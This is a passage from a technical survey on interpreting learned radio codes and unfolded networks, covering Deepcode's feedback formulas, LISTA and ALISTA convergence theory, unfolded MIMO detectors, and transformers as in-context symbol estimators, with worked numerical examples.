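The encoders were tractable largely because of their inputs and outputs. Each output bit of TurboAE-binary depends on five input bits, and the researchers could run the network on any input they liked. In KO, the values inside the encoder were nearly binary as well. A formula for an encoder also holds on every radio channel, since the encoder doesn't take the received signal as input. But the TurboAE formulas describe only how the outputs depend on the inputs, not how the 100 feature maps in each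 hidden layer produce the result, so they would not satisfy the conditions on intermediate steps that Palumbo and colleagues propose.

TurboAE's decoder takes 300 real numbers as input, so it has no truth table. Sampling is also less reliable because the errors that matter are rare. If a decoder gets one bit in 10,000 wrong, a formula that agrees with it on 99.9% of bits could still have about ten times its BER. The classical design passes a single LLR per message bit between rounds, but the learned decoder passes more than one number per bit and also uses different networks in different rounds.

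Those numbers would be a good place to start. For messages of up to 40 bits, a researcher can compute both the LLRs that BCJR would pass on after each round and the exact LLRs. A linear probe could then test whether the learned decoder's intermediate values follow BCJR's LLRs or move directly towards the exact ones. If they followed BCJR's for the first few rounds and then diverged, researchers could examine the later rounds for the source of the advantage above 0.5 dB.

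## Deepcode: explaining a code that uses feedback

The TurboAE and KO encoders compute every symbol before transmission, so their output doesn't depend on the channel noise. Deepcode's receiver sends back what it received, and the encoder adapts later symbols to the noise in earlier ones. Kim, Jiang and colleagues presented it in *Deepcode* (2018) as the first learned code to beat the best hand-designed ones. The Chicago group that found TurboAE's formulas later wrote formulas for a Deepcode-like encoder and decoder, first with 43 learned constants and then with 90. The formulas work well as a code, but they come from small retrained versions of Deepcode, so the original network may work differently.

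### What feedback can improve

In a channel with feedback, the receiver returns each received value to the transmitter before the next transmission. If the transmitter sent x and gets back y = x + n, it subtracts x to get the noise n exactly. If the return link is also noisy, the transmitter gets n plus the noise of that link.

Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per transmitted symbol, at which a code can make the error probability as small as one likes by using longer and longer messages. Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, in which the noise on each symbol is independent of the rest. Past noise does not help predict the next noise value, so feedback can't let the next symbol carry more information.

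Feedback can still make a short message more reliable. Suppose a channel loses 10% of all bits, which gives it a capacity of 0.9 bits per transmission. With feedback, the transmitter can repeat each lost bit until it arrives. This takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, transmissions per bit, so the link reaches capacity without any code. Without feedback, the transmitter needs a long code to get close to capacity.

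Schalkwijk and Kailath's classical 1966 scheme for Gaussian noise sends the whole message as one number on a fine scale. The transmitter then repeatedly sends the receiver's remaining estimation error, amplified to full power. Each repetition divides the variance of the error by 1 + SNR. At 0 dB this halves the variance, a gain of half a bit per symbol, which equals the capacity at that SNR. A 50-bit message needs about 10¹⁵ levels, so in practice rounding errors or slight noise on the feedback link ruin the scheme. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that no linear code performs well when the feedback is noisy.

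### How Deepcode works

Deepcode sends 50 message bits in two phases. In the first, it transmits the bits uncoded, as −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1. In the second, it transmits 100 real-valued parity symbols, two for each bit.

Deepcode's encoder computes the parity symbols with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state has 50 numbers, called hidden units. At step i, the encoder receives the message bit, the noise added to that bit in the first phase, and the noise added to the two parity symbols of the previous step. The decoder has two layers of gated recurrent units, a more elaborate type of recurrent network. Each layer processes the received values both forwards and backwards, so later parity symbols can influence the decision on an earlier bit.

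Kim and colleagues trained both networks together on 4 million simulated messages. At 2 dB with noiseless feedback, Deepcode's BER was about a hundredth that of a turbo code without feedback and about a thousandth that of the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme. The second gap is partly due to rounding errors, because Kim and colleagues ran the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme with 16-bit numbers.

They also plotted the parity symbols against the noise from the first phase. When the transmitter sent +1 and the noise was positive, the receiver probably had the right bit already, and both parity symbols stayed near zero. When the noise was negative, one parity symbol was roughly proportional to the noise and the other to its negative. Gaussian noise is harmful only half the time, so this rule uses half the average power of always sending the noise. The copies of the noise can therefore be 3 dB stronger for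 the same average power.

The plots left much unexplained. The parity symbols also correlated with the two or three preceding bits, and Kim and colleagues wrote that Deepcode's use of the feedback "remains mysterious".

### Shrinking the network by retraining it

Deepcode has over 65,000 parameters. In *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code*, Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2024) noticed that only about 13 of the 50 hidden units had large weights in the layer that produces the parity symbols. They tried two standard ways of compressing the trained network: projecting its dynamics onto fewer dimensions, and training a small network to imitate it. Both gave a higher BER than training a small network from scratch, so they continued with networks of five and seven hidden units trained from scratch.

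They then set the smallest weights of the encoder to zero and retrained the decoder. In the five-unit network, they could remove half of the weights from the inputs and 60% of the weights between hidden units before the BER rose sharply.

Zhou and colleagues next measured how long each input affects the parity symbols. They changed one input at step 5 and counted the steps at which the parity symbols changed by more than 5% of the largest change. At 0 dB, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, changing the first-phase noise by 1 affected two steps in the five-unit network, three in the seven-unit network and four in the original Deepcode. The effects of very large changes lasted longer, up to three steps with five units and six in the original. With seven units, the effect of changing the noise on the parity symbols also lasted up to six steps, so they infer that seven units may be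 enough.

After pruning, three of the five hidden units depended only on the current bit and its first-phase noise. The other two, called A and B here, depended on the noise on the previous parity symbols and on the previous hidden state. A was nearly always close to +1 and B close to −1, so they cancelled in the parity symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore studied the rare steps at which one of the two left its usual value. A did so only when the previous bit was 0 and the noise was unusually large, and B only when the previous bit was 1.

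### The formulas

Let nᵢ be the first-phase noise on bit i, pᵢ and qᵢ its two parity symbols, and uᵢ and vᵢ the noise on them. Write harm(nᵢ) for a function that equals nᵢ if the noise pushes the received value towards the wrong bit, and 0 otherwise. Apart from power scaling, the encoder is then

pᵢ = e₁·harm(nᵢ) − e₂(Aᵢ + Bᵢ)

qᵢ = −e₁·harm(nᵢ) − e₂(Aᵢ + Bᵢ)

If the previous bit was 0, Bᵢ is −1 and

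Aᵢ = tanh(k₄ − k₁nᵢ₋₁ + k₂uᵢ₋₁ − k₃vᵢ₋₁)

The function tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1. If the previous bit was 1, Aᵢ is 1 and Bᵢ follows the same formula with −k₄ in place of k₄.

The two parity symbols thus carry two separate messages. Their difference contains only the noise on the current bit, and their sum contains only the correction for the previous bit. The decoder uses both. With yᵢ as the received bit and rᵢ and sᵢ as the received parity symbols, it computes

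tanh(d₁yᵢ − d₂(rᵢ − sᵢ) − d₃(rᵢ₊₁ + sᵢ₊₁) + d₄)

It does this with five different sets of constants and takes a weighted sum of the results, whose sign gives the bit.

Zhou and colleagues trained the constants as they would train a network, by minimising the decoding loss, rather than fitting them to Deepcode's outputs.

### Following one bit

The noise values and constants in this example are invented. Every encoder constant is 1 except k₄, which is 4. The decoder is reduced to a single score, with weight 1 on the received bit and weight ½ on each parity term. A negative score means the bit is 0.

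The message bit is 0, so the transmitter sends −1. Noise of +1.5 turns this into 0.5, which looks like a 1. The noise is harmful, so the encoder sends parity symbols of 1.5 and −1.5. If they arrive intact, half their difference is 1.5. The score is then 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is correct. Zhou and colleagues call this first-order correction.

Suppose that noise of −1.4 and +1.2 hits the two parity symbols. They arrive as 0.1 and −0.3, half their difference is only 0.2, and the score is 0.3, so the bit is wrong again. But the feedback gives the transmitter these noise values, and at the next step A becomes tanh(4 − 1.5 − 1.4 − 1.2) = tanh(−0.1), or about −0.1, instead of 1. A and B no longer cancel, so both of the next parity symbols rise by 1.1. If they arrive intact, half their sum is 1.1 and the score falls to 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8. This second-order correction works even if the encoder is also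 correcting the next bit, because the two copies of that bit's noise cancel in the sum.

The second-order correction can fail too. If the noise on this second pair is −1.3 and −1.1, half the pair's sum drops to −0.1 and the score is 0.4. The formulas for the five-unit network include no further correction for this bit.

The seven-unit network has two more units, called C and D here, which add −e₃(Cᵢ − Dᵢ) to both parity symbols. Both are usually close to 1. The formula for C is

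Cᵢ = tanh(m₁uᵢ₋₁ + m₂vᵢ₋₁ + m₃Aᵢ₋₁ + m₄Dᵢ₋₁ + m₅)

and the formula for D mirrors it. With every constant equal to 1, C becomes tanh(−1.3 − 1.1 − 0.1 + 1 + 1), or about −0.5. Both parity symbols two steps after the original bit then rise by about 1.5, and the score ends at −1.1. This third-order correction needs a large noise on the bit itself, noise of opposite signs on its own parity symbols and noise of the same sign on the next pair, so it is rarely active.

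### What the simpler formulas missed

Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2024), in *Higher-order Interpretations of Deepcode, a Learned Feedback Code*, found out what C and D are for by studying errors. They ran the five-unit formulas and the seven-unit network on the same messages with the same noise at 0 dB, and collected the cases where only the formulas failed. They then correlated the value of the failed bit with every noise value up to four steps away.

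| Noise value | Correlation with the failed bit |
|---|---|
| First parity symbol, next step | 0.956 |
| Second parity symbol, next step | 0.952 |
| First parity symbol, same step | 0.849 |
| Second parity symbol, same step | −0.840 |
| The bit itself, first phase | −0.799 |

All other correlations were below 0.1 in size. Message bits and noise are independent, so these correlations would all be zero over all transmissions. They appear because the researchers selected failures, and the noise that harms a 0 has the opposite sign to the noise that harms a 1.

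A clustering algorithm then divided the failures into two groups, one for each bit value. In the group for 0, the noise followed the pattern in the example above, including large negative noise on both parity symbols of the next step. The error analysis explained units that were already known, since the first 2024 paper had given the encoder formulas with C and D in an appendix. Comparing two systems on identical noise is still a good method because it shows exactly which events the simpler account cannot handle.

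Third-order correction of one bit can cause an error in the next. In the example, it raises the sum of a parity pair to 2.9 to help the original bit, but the decoder also uses this sum as the second-order correction for the following bit. If the following bit is a 1 that arrived intact as +1, its score becomes 1 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.4, and the decoder gets it wrong.

The encoder reduces this over-correction by making C and D depend on each other's previous value. Zhou and colleagues also designed a two-stage decoder. The first stage applies only first-order correction to each bit. The second tests how much each bit's result changes when it uses the later parity sums. A large change means those sums were probably meant for this bit, so the decoder adjusts the scores of the neighbouring bits. With the three-order encoder at 0 dB, this decoder had a BER of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for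 a one-stage decoder that used the same parity sums.

### Error rates of the formulas and the networks

The next table gives BERs with noiseless feedback. "Two-order" and "three-order" refer to the formulas for five and seven units. The papers give exact values at 2 dB only for the five-unit case.

| Encoder | Decoder | BER at 0 dB | BER at 2 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-unit network | Five-unit network | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
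| Two-order formulas | Five-unit network | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Five-unit network | Two-order formulas | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two-order formulas | Two-order formulas | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Seven-unit network | Seven-unit network | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Three-order formulas | Seven-unit network | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Three-order formulas | Two-stage formulas | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | |

At 0 dB, the two-order formulas have nearly the same BER as the five-unit network, but about 19 times that of the seven-unit network. The three-order formulas have only about twice the seven-unit network's BER. At −1 dB, they still have a higher BER than the original 50-unit Deepcode, presumably because even longer runs of harmful noise become common.

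At 2 dB the order is reversed. The two-order formulas have a lower BER than the three-order formulas and the original Deepcode. Their BER is about a fifteenth of the five-unit network's. Zhou and colleagues suspect that networks learn poorly when there are few errors to learn from. This is plausible, since the 4 million messages in Deepcode's original training contain 200 million bits, and a BER of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ would mean about two errors among them.

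This result is welcome to a code designer, but it counts against the formulas as an explanation of the network, because a formula that makes a fifteenth of the network's errors is not computing the same thing. Plots by Zhou and colleagues show one difference. As the SNR rises, the five-unit network's parity symbols change from the bent curve of harm(n) to a flatter, almost straight line, while the formulas still produce the bent curve.

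With noisy feedback, the transmitter can't tell exactly when the first-phase noise was harmful. The bend in the curve moves away from zero, and the encoder also sends corrections for some noise that looks slightly harmless. Two more constants let the formulas account for this shift. When the feedback is very noisy, the networks and formulas all have similar BERs.

### Does the original Deepcode work this way?

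A matching BER does not show which formulas a network uses, if any. The formulas of Zhou and colleagues have eight variants, which differ in the signs of the terms and in whether the sum or the difference of the parity symbols carries the correction for the previous bit. The variants send different symbols for the same message and noise, but their BERs at 0 dB all lie between 7.6 and 8.0 × 10⁻⁵.

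Retraining further weakens the link to the original. A new network trained on the same task may find another solution, as the networks for modular addition did in *The Clock and the Pizza*. When Zhou and colleagues trained their own version of Deepcode with the same 50 units, a change of 1 in the first-phase noise affected three steps instead of the original's four. Deepcode itself is also several networks, because Kim and colleagues trained a separate one for each SNR.

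The only direct evidence about the 50-unit network is the bent curve, the correlations with earlier bits and the influence lengths. These support first-order correction and some kind of memory. Neither 2024 paper looks in the original network's hidden state for A, B, C or D, or for the division into sum and difference.

A researcher could easily test the formulas on the original encoder. With noiseless feedback, the encoder's inputs are bits and noise values, so the researcher can choose them freely. They could fix the bit at 0, its noise at +1.5 and the noise on its second parity symbol at +1.2, then lower the noise on the first parity symbol step by step. With the example's constants, the sum of the next parity pair should stay near zero at first, rise steeply when the noise on the first parity symbol is around −1.3, and level off at 4. If the bit is 1 and the noise values are the same,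 the sum should not change. The original encoder's constants will differ, and its sum and difference may have swapped roles, but a curve of another shape would contradict the explanation.

A broader comparison would fit the constants to the original encoder's outputs on half of the data and measure the squared error on the other half. It should report the error separately for the rare noise patterns that trigger second- and third-order correction, because they would barely affect an average over all steps. A substitution test could then replace the original encoder with the fitted formulas and keep the original decoder. In the published combinations of formulas and networks, the constants were chosen to minimise the decoding loss, so the formulas could implement any code that the other half of the system can decode.

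Activation patching could test the hidden units themselves. A researcher would look for directions in the 50-unit hidden state that behave like A and B, then hold them at their usual values. Most messages should decode as before, and new errors should occur where noise has spoiled the first-order correction. If errors appeared everywhere, those directions would have some other function.

The method of Zhou and colleagues still identifies a mechanism that is sufficient for most of Deepcode's performance at 0 dB and simple enough to analyse. An engineer who wants a good feedback code can use the formulas instead of the network, whether or not they describe the original. But predicting when a deployed Deepcode will fail requires the missing comparison.

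### Later feedback codes

*LightCode* (2024) introduces a much smaller learned code, in which the transmitter sends a short message over several rounds of feedback. It fits a linear formula to the symbol that the trained encoder sends in each round, but this formula no longer holds in later rounds. *On non-linearities of simple learned AWGN feedback codes*, by Zhou, Devroye and colleagues, reduces both LightCode and Deepcode to one bit and two rounds and derives the optimal decoder for this case, so at least the decoding rule no longer has to be learned. *Deep Broadcast Feedback Codes* (2025) offers initial interpretations of learned codes for one transmitter and several receivers, a setting in which feedback can raise capacity.

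The Chicago group has since moved from explaining learned codes to replacing them. Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Posterior-Mean Feedback Codes for AWGN Channels*, call their earlier interpretations "approximations of learned codes" and derive a nonlinear code from probability theory instead. The message selects one of several evenly spaced levels Θ. After each round, the transmitter uses the feedback to calculate the receiver's posterior mean, the average of all levels weighted by their probability given what has arrived so far. It then sends

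X = g(Θ − posterior mean)

where g scales the symbol to the power allotted to that round. Zhou and colleagues prove that subtracting the posterior mean minimises the transmit power among all encoders that keep the levels equally far apart.

This code suggests a reason for the bent curve in Deepcode. Suppose a single bit is sent as +1 with a noise variance of 1, so that the posterior mean is tanh(y). If the noise is +1.5, the receiver gets 2.5, the posterior mean is 0.99 and the transmitter has almost nothing to correct. If the noise is −1.5, the receiver gets −0.5, the posterior mean is −0.46 and the correction is 1.46. As in Deepcode, the correction is small for harmless noise and large for harmful noise. However, it can never exceed 2 here, whereas harm(n) has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues found a similar match with LightCode for three-bit messages. For the outermost levels, both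 codes send little when the noise pushes the received value outwards, because there is no neighbouring level to confuse it with.

For three bits in nine symbols with noiseless feedback, the new code has a lower block error rate than LightCode at every SNR tested, with eight learned constants compared with LightCode's roughly 7,300 parameters. With noisy feedback, however, the transmitter's estimate of the posterior mean diverges from the receiver's. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a version in which the receiver sends back the posterior mean. This version also learns a different weighting of the message bits for each round. In one example with two bits, the fourth round mainly separates messages that differ in the first bit, and the sixth round mainly separates those that differ in the second. Zhou and colleagues did not impose this alternation and leave its theoretical explanation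 as an open problem.

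## LISTA: a network built from a known algorithm

Researchers found the formulas for Deepcode after it was trained, so it remains uncertain whether the original network follows them. Deep unfolding instead starts with a known algorithm and turns its iterations into layers with trainable constants. LISTA was the first such network, and eight years passed before researchers could prove much about what its trained constants have to be, even though it seems interpretable by construction because each layer corresponds to a step in a textbook algorithm.

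### One step of ISTA

LISTA recovers a sparse vector x, one whose entries are mostly zero, from measurements b = Ax, possibly with noise. The matrix A usually has fewer rows than columns. In radio, the entries of x could be the strengths of echoes at 500 possible delays, of which only a few occur, and b could hold the values received at 250 pilots. Infinitely many vectors fit such measurements, so the algorithm also has to use the fact that x is sparse. A common approach, called LASSO, is to minimise

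½‖b − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term penalises a poor fit to the measurements. The second adds up the sizes of all entries, which favours vectors with many zeros. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves this problem by repeating

xₖ₊₁ = η(xₖ + Aᵀ(b − Axₖ)/L)

The expression in brackets is a gradient step, which improves the fit. L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA so that the step does not overshoot. The function η is soft thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by θ = λ/L and sets entries smaller than θ in magnitude to zero.

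For example, let A have columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the true x be (2, 0), so b is also (2, 0). With L = 2 and λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Starting from zero, the gradient step gives Aᵀb/2 = (1, 0.6), and soft thresholding reduces this to (0.5, 0.1). The second entry should be zero, but the columns have an inner product of 0.6, so part of the first entry's signal leaks into the second. The next gradient step gives (1.22, 0.5), and thresholding reduces this to (0.72, 0).

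Further steps approach (1, 0) instead of (2, 0). At (1, 0), the gradient step adds 0.5 to the first entry and the threshold subtracts it again. A smaller λ reduces this bias but makes ISTA slower.

### Freeing the matrices

The same step can be written as

xₖ₊₁ = η(W₁b + W₂xₖ)

with W₁ = Aᵀ/L and W₂ = I − AᵀA/L, where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the off-diagonal entries of W₂ are −0.3, so a large first entry pushes the second one down. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept this form, fixed the number of steps and trained W₁, W₂ and the thresholds. They called the result learned ISTA, or LISTA.

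They trained it to reproduce the LASSO solution, which a slower algorithm had computed in advance. The data were image patches of 10 × 10 pixels, and A had 100 or 400 columns. With 100 columns, LISTA had a squared error of 1.50 after one step and 0.52 after seven, while FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, had an error of 21 after one step. FISTA needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA with 100 columns, and 35 steps with 400 columns.

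Gregor and LeCun attribute this speed to specialisation, since LISTA only has to work on inputs that resemble its training data. They also warn that running LISTA for more steps than in training may not bring it closer to the solution. ISTA does get closer with more steps, even though its steps have the same form.

The original LISTA uses the same matrices and thresholds in every layer, but later versions give each layer its own. With 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, the two matrices of one layer contain 375,000 numbers, and the architecture does not require any of them to depend on A. The survey *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) accordingly lists as one of LISTA's open issues that it is hard to get a sense of what the learned parameters look like.

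### Why the two matrices must agree

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, proved that a LISTA network with separate weights in each layer can converge to the true x only if

W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0 and θ → 0

as the number of layers grows. The theorem assumes that there is no noise, that the entries of W₂ stay bounded, and that the network starts from zero. The network must also converge uniformly for all vectors with entries up to a size B and at most s non-zero entries, where s is at least 2.

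The core of the proof is short. Once the output has reached x, another layer must leave it there. Soft thresholding subtracts θ from the size of each non-zero entry, so for these entries

(W₂ + W₁A − I)x = θ · sign(x)

If x doubles, the left side doubles, but the right side stays the same because the signs do not change. Both equations can hold only if both sides are zero. The threshold must therefore be zero, and since the argument covers every permitted x, W₂ must equal I − W₁A.

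With this coupling, each layer again computes xₖ + W₁(b − Axₖ) before thresholding, so it uses the residual b − Axₖ to correct the current estimate. The theorem also shows why ISTA's constant threshold is unsuitable for recovering the true x, as the bias in the example suggests. The theorem does not conflict with Gregor and LeCun's shared thresholds, because their target was the biased LASSO solution.

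Chen and colleagues checked the theorem on an ordinary LISTA network with 16 layers, 250 measurements and 500 unknowns. When they trained it without noise, both the threshold and the difference between W₂ and I − W₁A fell towards zero in the later layers. The Deepcode studies lack this kind of direct evidence about a trained network's weights. Chen and colleagues then built the coupling into the network, so W₂ was no longer a separate matrix. The final accuracy stayed the same, and the intermediate layers became more accurate.

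A second theorem concerns speed. For each column aᵢ of A, choose a vector wᵢ with wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1 that overlaps as little as possible with the other columns, and let μ be the largest overlap that remains under the best choice. If s < (1 + 1/μ)/2, there are weights and thresholds that keep the error after k layers below

sB(2μs − μ)ᵏ

plus a constant times the noise level. If μ is 0.1, the condition allows up to five non-zero entries. With three, the bound halves at every layer, and with five it shrinks by only 10%.

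The experiments do not meet this condition. If the vectors wᵢ are the columns of W, then WᵀA is a 500 × 500 matrix with ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most 250. It follows that μ is at least 0.045, so the theorem covers signals with at most 11 non-zero entries. The simulated signals had 50 on average. The theorem therefore makes the network's fast convergence on them plausible but does not guarantee it.

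Chen and colleagues also compared the network with ISTA using a hand-made rule that starts with a large threshold and gradually lowers it. The rule helped, but the learned matrices gave a much larger speed-up, so the shrinking thresholds alone do not explain LISTA's advantage.

### Computing the matrix instead of learning it

The coupling fixes W₂ once W₁ is given, but leaves W₁ unexplained. *ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) obtains W₁ from A without training data. It sets W₁ = γWᵀ, with a separate step size γ for each layer and one matrix W for the whole network. It chooses W by minimising the sum of the squared entries of WᵀA, subject to wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1 for every column. Each wᵢ then responds fully to its own column of A and as little as possible to the others.

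In the two-by-two example, w₁ = (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with the first column and 0 with the second, while w₂ = (0, 1.25) has an inner product of 0 with the first and 1 with the second. With γ = 1 and no threshold, a single step gives Wᵀb = (2, 0), the exact answer. ISTA instead uses the columns of A, which leaves the overlap of 0.6. When A has more columns than rows, no W can remove all the overlap, so the network still needs several layers and thresholds.

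Only the step sizes and thresholds remain to be learned. The next table shows the number of learned parameters in a 16-layer network with 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, using formulas from *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) where available.

| Network | What training sets | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA with separate layers | Two matrices and a threshold per layer | 6,000,016 |
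| Coupled LISTA | One matrix and a threshold per layer | 2,000,016 |
| Tied LISTA | One matrix in total, a step size and a threshold per layer | 125,032 |
| ALISTA | A step size and a threshold per layer | 32 |

In tests without noise, ALISTA reached the lowest final error of the four networks, and ordinary LISTA was clearly the worst. At SNRs of 20, 30 and 40 dB, ALISTA performed about as well as the coupled and tied networks and better than ordinary LISTA. ALISTA trained in 6 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for a coupled network on the same graphics card.

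The theory also gives the thresholds a meaning. Under the same condition on s as before, and without noise, Liu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer if γ is 1, or close enough to it, and

θ = γμ × (largest remaining error)

where the error is summed over all entries and the maximum runs over all permitted signals. The formula follows from the leakage between columns. In the ISTA example, an error of e in the first entry adds 0.3e to the second, so a threshold of 0.3e is just enough to keep the second entry at zero. After the second step e is 1.28, which calls for a threshold of 0.384. The first entry then becomes 0.72 + 0.64 − 0.384 = 0.976, and e falls by 20%. If the threshold keeps shrinking with the error, the estimate approaches (2, 0) and no longer stops at (1, 0).

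ALISTA's trained values largely agree with this account. The step sizes stay within a limited range, and the ratio θ/γ follows the largest remaining error from layer to layer. However, the trained network produces some nonzero entries that should be zero, which thresholds obeying the formula would prevent. Liu and colleagues found that smaller thresholds produce more of these false entries but a better final result, since the false entries are small and easy to remove afterwards. The trained threshold therefore balances false entries against bias.

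ALISTA's accuracy shows that the formula for W is sufficient, but not that ordinary LISTA learns the same matrix. The step sizes and thresholds could adapt to the new W, just as TurboAE's decoder could adapt when researchers simplified its encoder. Ordinary LISTA also has higher error, which suggests that its weights differ from the formula in a way that affects accuracy. One could check this by computing W from A and measuring its distance from the trained W₁ in each layer, after accounting for the step size.

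The formula also has limits. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) reports that ALISTA fails in its setup. Its own network keeps A and learns only step sizes. A network fitted to one A can also fail when A changes. Liu and colleagues added random errors to A with a standard deviation of up to a third or a half of a typical entry's size. Even when trained on data with such errors, ALISTA did worse than FISTA, which needs no training. A version with an extra network that computes W from the altered A did better than FISTA within the range of errors it had trained on.

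Later designs differ in how much they learn. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes HyperLISTA, which adds a momentum term and is simpler than ALISTA. In *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020) point out that constants trained to work on average are often poor for an individual signal. They use a recurrent network to choose the step sizes and thresholds for each signal, which improves accuracy, especially when there are few measurements. The role of each threshold is still clear, but the rule that sets it is now inside an opaque network. The theory suggests one hypothesis about this rule, that the recurrent network estimates the remaining error of the signal at hand.

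### Unfolded radio detectors

Detecting symbols from several antennas is a similar problem, y = Hx + n, except that x consists of constellation symbols and is not sparse. The matrix H also changes with the radio channel, so a detector cannot build one fixed H into its weights as LISTA does with A. DetNet, which Ye and colleagues use as their example of deep unfolding, is based on projected gradient descent. Each iteration takes a gradient step to improve the fit, then moves the result towards the permitted symbol values.

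*In-Memory Computing Enabled Deep MIMO Detection to Support Ultra-Low-Latency Communications* (2025) adapts DetNet to chips that calculate inside their memory. Each block of the resulting detector forms a linear combination of its inputs and passes it to a two-layer network. In simulations, the detector came close to the accuracy of maximum-likelihood detection, which chooses the symbols most likely to have produced y. If all symbols are equally likely and H is known exactly, no detector gets fewer symbol vectors wrong than maximum-likelihood detection, so an unconstrained network could have gained little accuracy over this one.

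The detector is less flexible than DeepRx, though, because it relies on the model y = Hx + n and needs a separate estimate of H. DeepRx can use the data symbols to estimate the channel more accurately.

The constants in such a block may no longer have the meaning they had in the algorithm. A gradient step computes x + δHᵀ(y − Hx), so the terms Hᵀy and HᵀHx must have weights of equal size and opposite sign. The weights in a freely trained linear combination need not satisfy this condition, but a researcher could compare them, much as Chen and colleagues compared W₂ with I − W₁A. The two-layer network is harder to check because a fully connected network can mix symbols, while the original projection treats each one separately. Changing one input at a time would show whether only the corresponding output changes.

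Unfolded networks differ greatly in how much of the algorithm survives. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, distinguish four designs.

| What training sets | Example | What keeps its original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | Steering a base station's beams | Every operation |
| Step sizes and the objective | LISTA | The form of each step |
| A correction to each step | Dividing power between links | The classical step before correction |
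| A network in place of each step | DeepSIC, a radio detector | The order in which estimates are refined |

They describe LISTA's interpretability as "structural here rather than global", because each layer may in effect solve a slightly different problem. In the power-allocation example, two small networks output a factor a and an offset b, which change the classical value w to aw + b. Since a = 1 and b = 0 would leave w unchanged, an engineer can see from a and b how far the network departs from the algorithm.

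DeepSIC departs furthest from its classical algorithm, which detects several users' symbols by estimating each one, subtracting the estimated interference from the received signal, and repeating. DeepSIC replaces each of these updates with a small network that outputs probabilities for one user's symbol. It can therefore handle nonlinear channels, for which the classical formula is wrong. But it needs retraining or adaptation when the channel statistics change, although Shlezinger and colleagues note that engineers can retrain single modules because the network is modular.

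The probabilities passed between layers are the only quantities left to interpret in DeepSIC, which has no step size or channel coefficient. If the training loss covers only the last layer's output, the earlier outputs need not be true probabilities, because they only have to be useful to the next layer. The loss can also include every layer's output, which encourages the intermediate values to remain probabilities. With simulated data, a researcher can check this at each layer by collecting all symbols to which the network assigned a probability of about 0.8 and measuring what fraction of them were actually sent.

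## Transformers that estimate signals from examples

DeepSIC needs retraining or adaptation when the channel statistics change. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can adapt to a new channel without changing its weights. It takes a list of pilot pairs, each a sent symbol and the resulting received sample, followed by one new sample, and estimates the symbol that produced the new sample. Machine-learning researchers call this in-context learning because the examples in the input, or context, determine the task.

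Softmax attention, the central operation of a transformer, has the same form as the optimal estimate of a symbol, and researchers have used this to prove that transformers can be optimal receivers. Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a particular trained model relies on them.

### Attention as a posterior mean

Suppose the receiver knows the channel h and wants the estimate of x with the smallest average squared error. This is the posterior mean, the average of all candidate symbols weighted by their probability given y. Treat complex numbers as vectors of two real numbers, with noise variance σ² in each. If all symbols are equally likely beforehand, the probability of candidate xᵢ is proportional to

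exp(−|y − hxᵢ|²/2σ²)

Expanding the square gives |y|² − 2y·hxᵢ + |hxᵢ|². The first term is the same for every candidate, and so is the last if all symbols have equal energy, as in QPSK. Both cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves the weights

wᵢ = exp(y·hxᵢ/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(y·hxⱼ/σ²)

This function is called a softmax, and an attention head performs the same calculation. It scores key vectors by their inner products with a query vector, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. Here the query is y/σ², the keys are the vectors hxᵢ and the values are the symbols xᵢ.

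For the symbols +1 and −1, the weighted average simplifies to tanh(hy/σ²). With h = 1, y = 0.5 and σ² = 0.5, this is tanh(1), or 0.76. The LLR of 2 for the same numbers gave probabilities of 0.88 for +1 and 0.12 for −1, so the average is again 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

16-QAM does not meet the equal-energy condition because the real part of a symbol can be 1 or 3. With h = 1, σ² = 1 and a received value of 1, the inner products are 1 and 3, so the softmax gives more weight to 3 even though the sample matches 1 exactly. To correct this, a head's scores would have to include the missing term, −|hxᵢ|²/2σ².

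### Received pilots in place of the channel

A real receiver does not know h, so it cannot compute the keys hxᵢ. Kunde, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Estimators for Wireless Communications* that received pilots can replace these keys. Their single attention layer gives each received pilot yₙ a weight proportional to exp(yᵀWyₙ), where y is the new sample and W is a trainable matrix. The estimated probability of a symbol is the total weight of the pilots that carried it.

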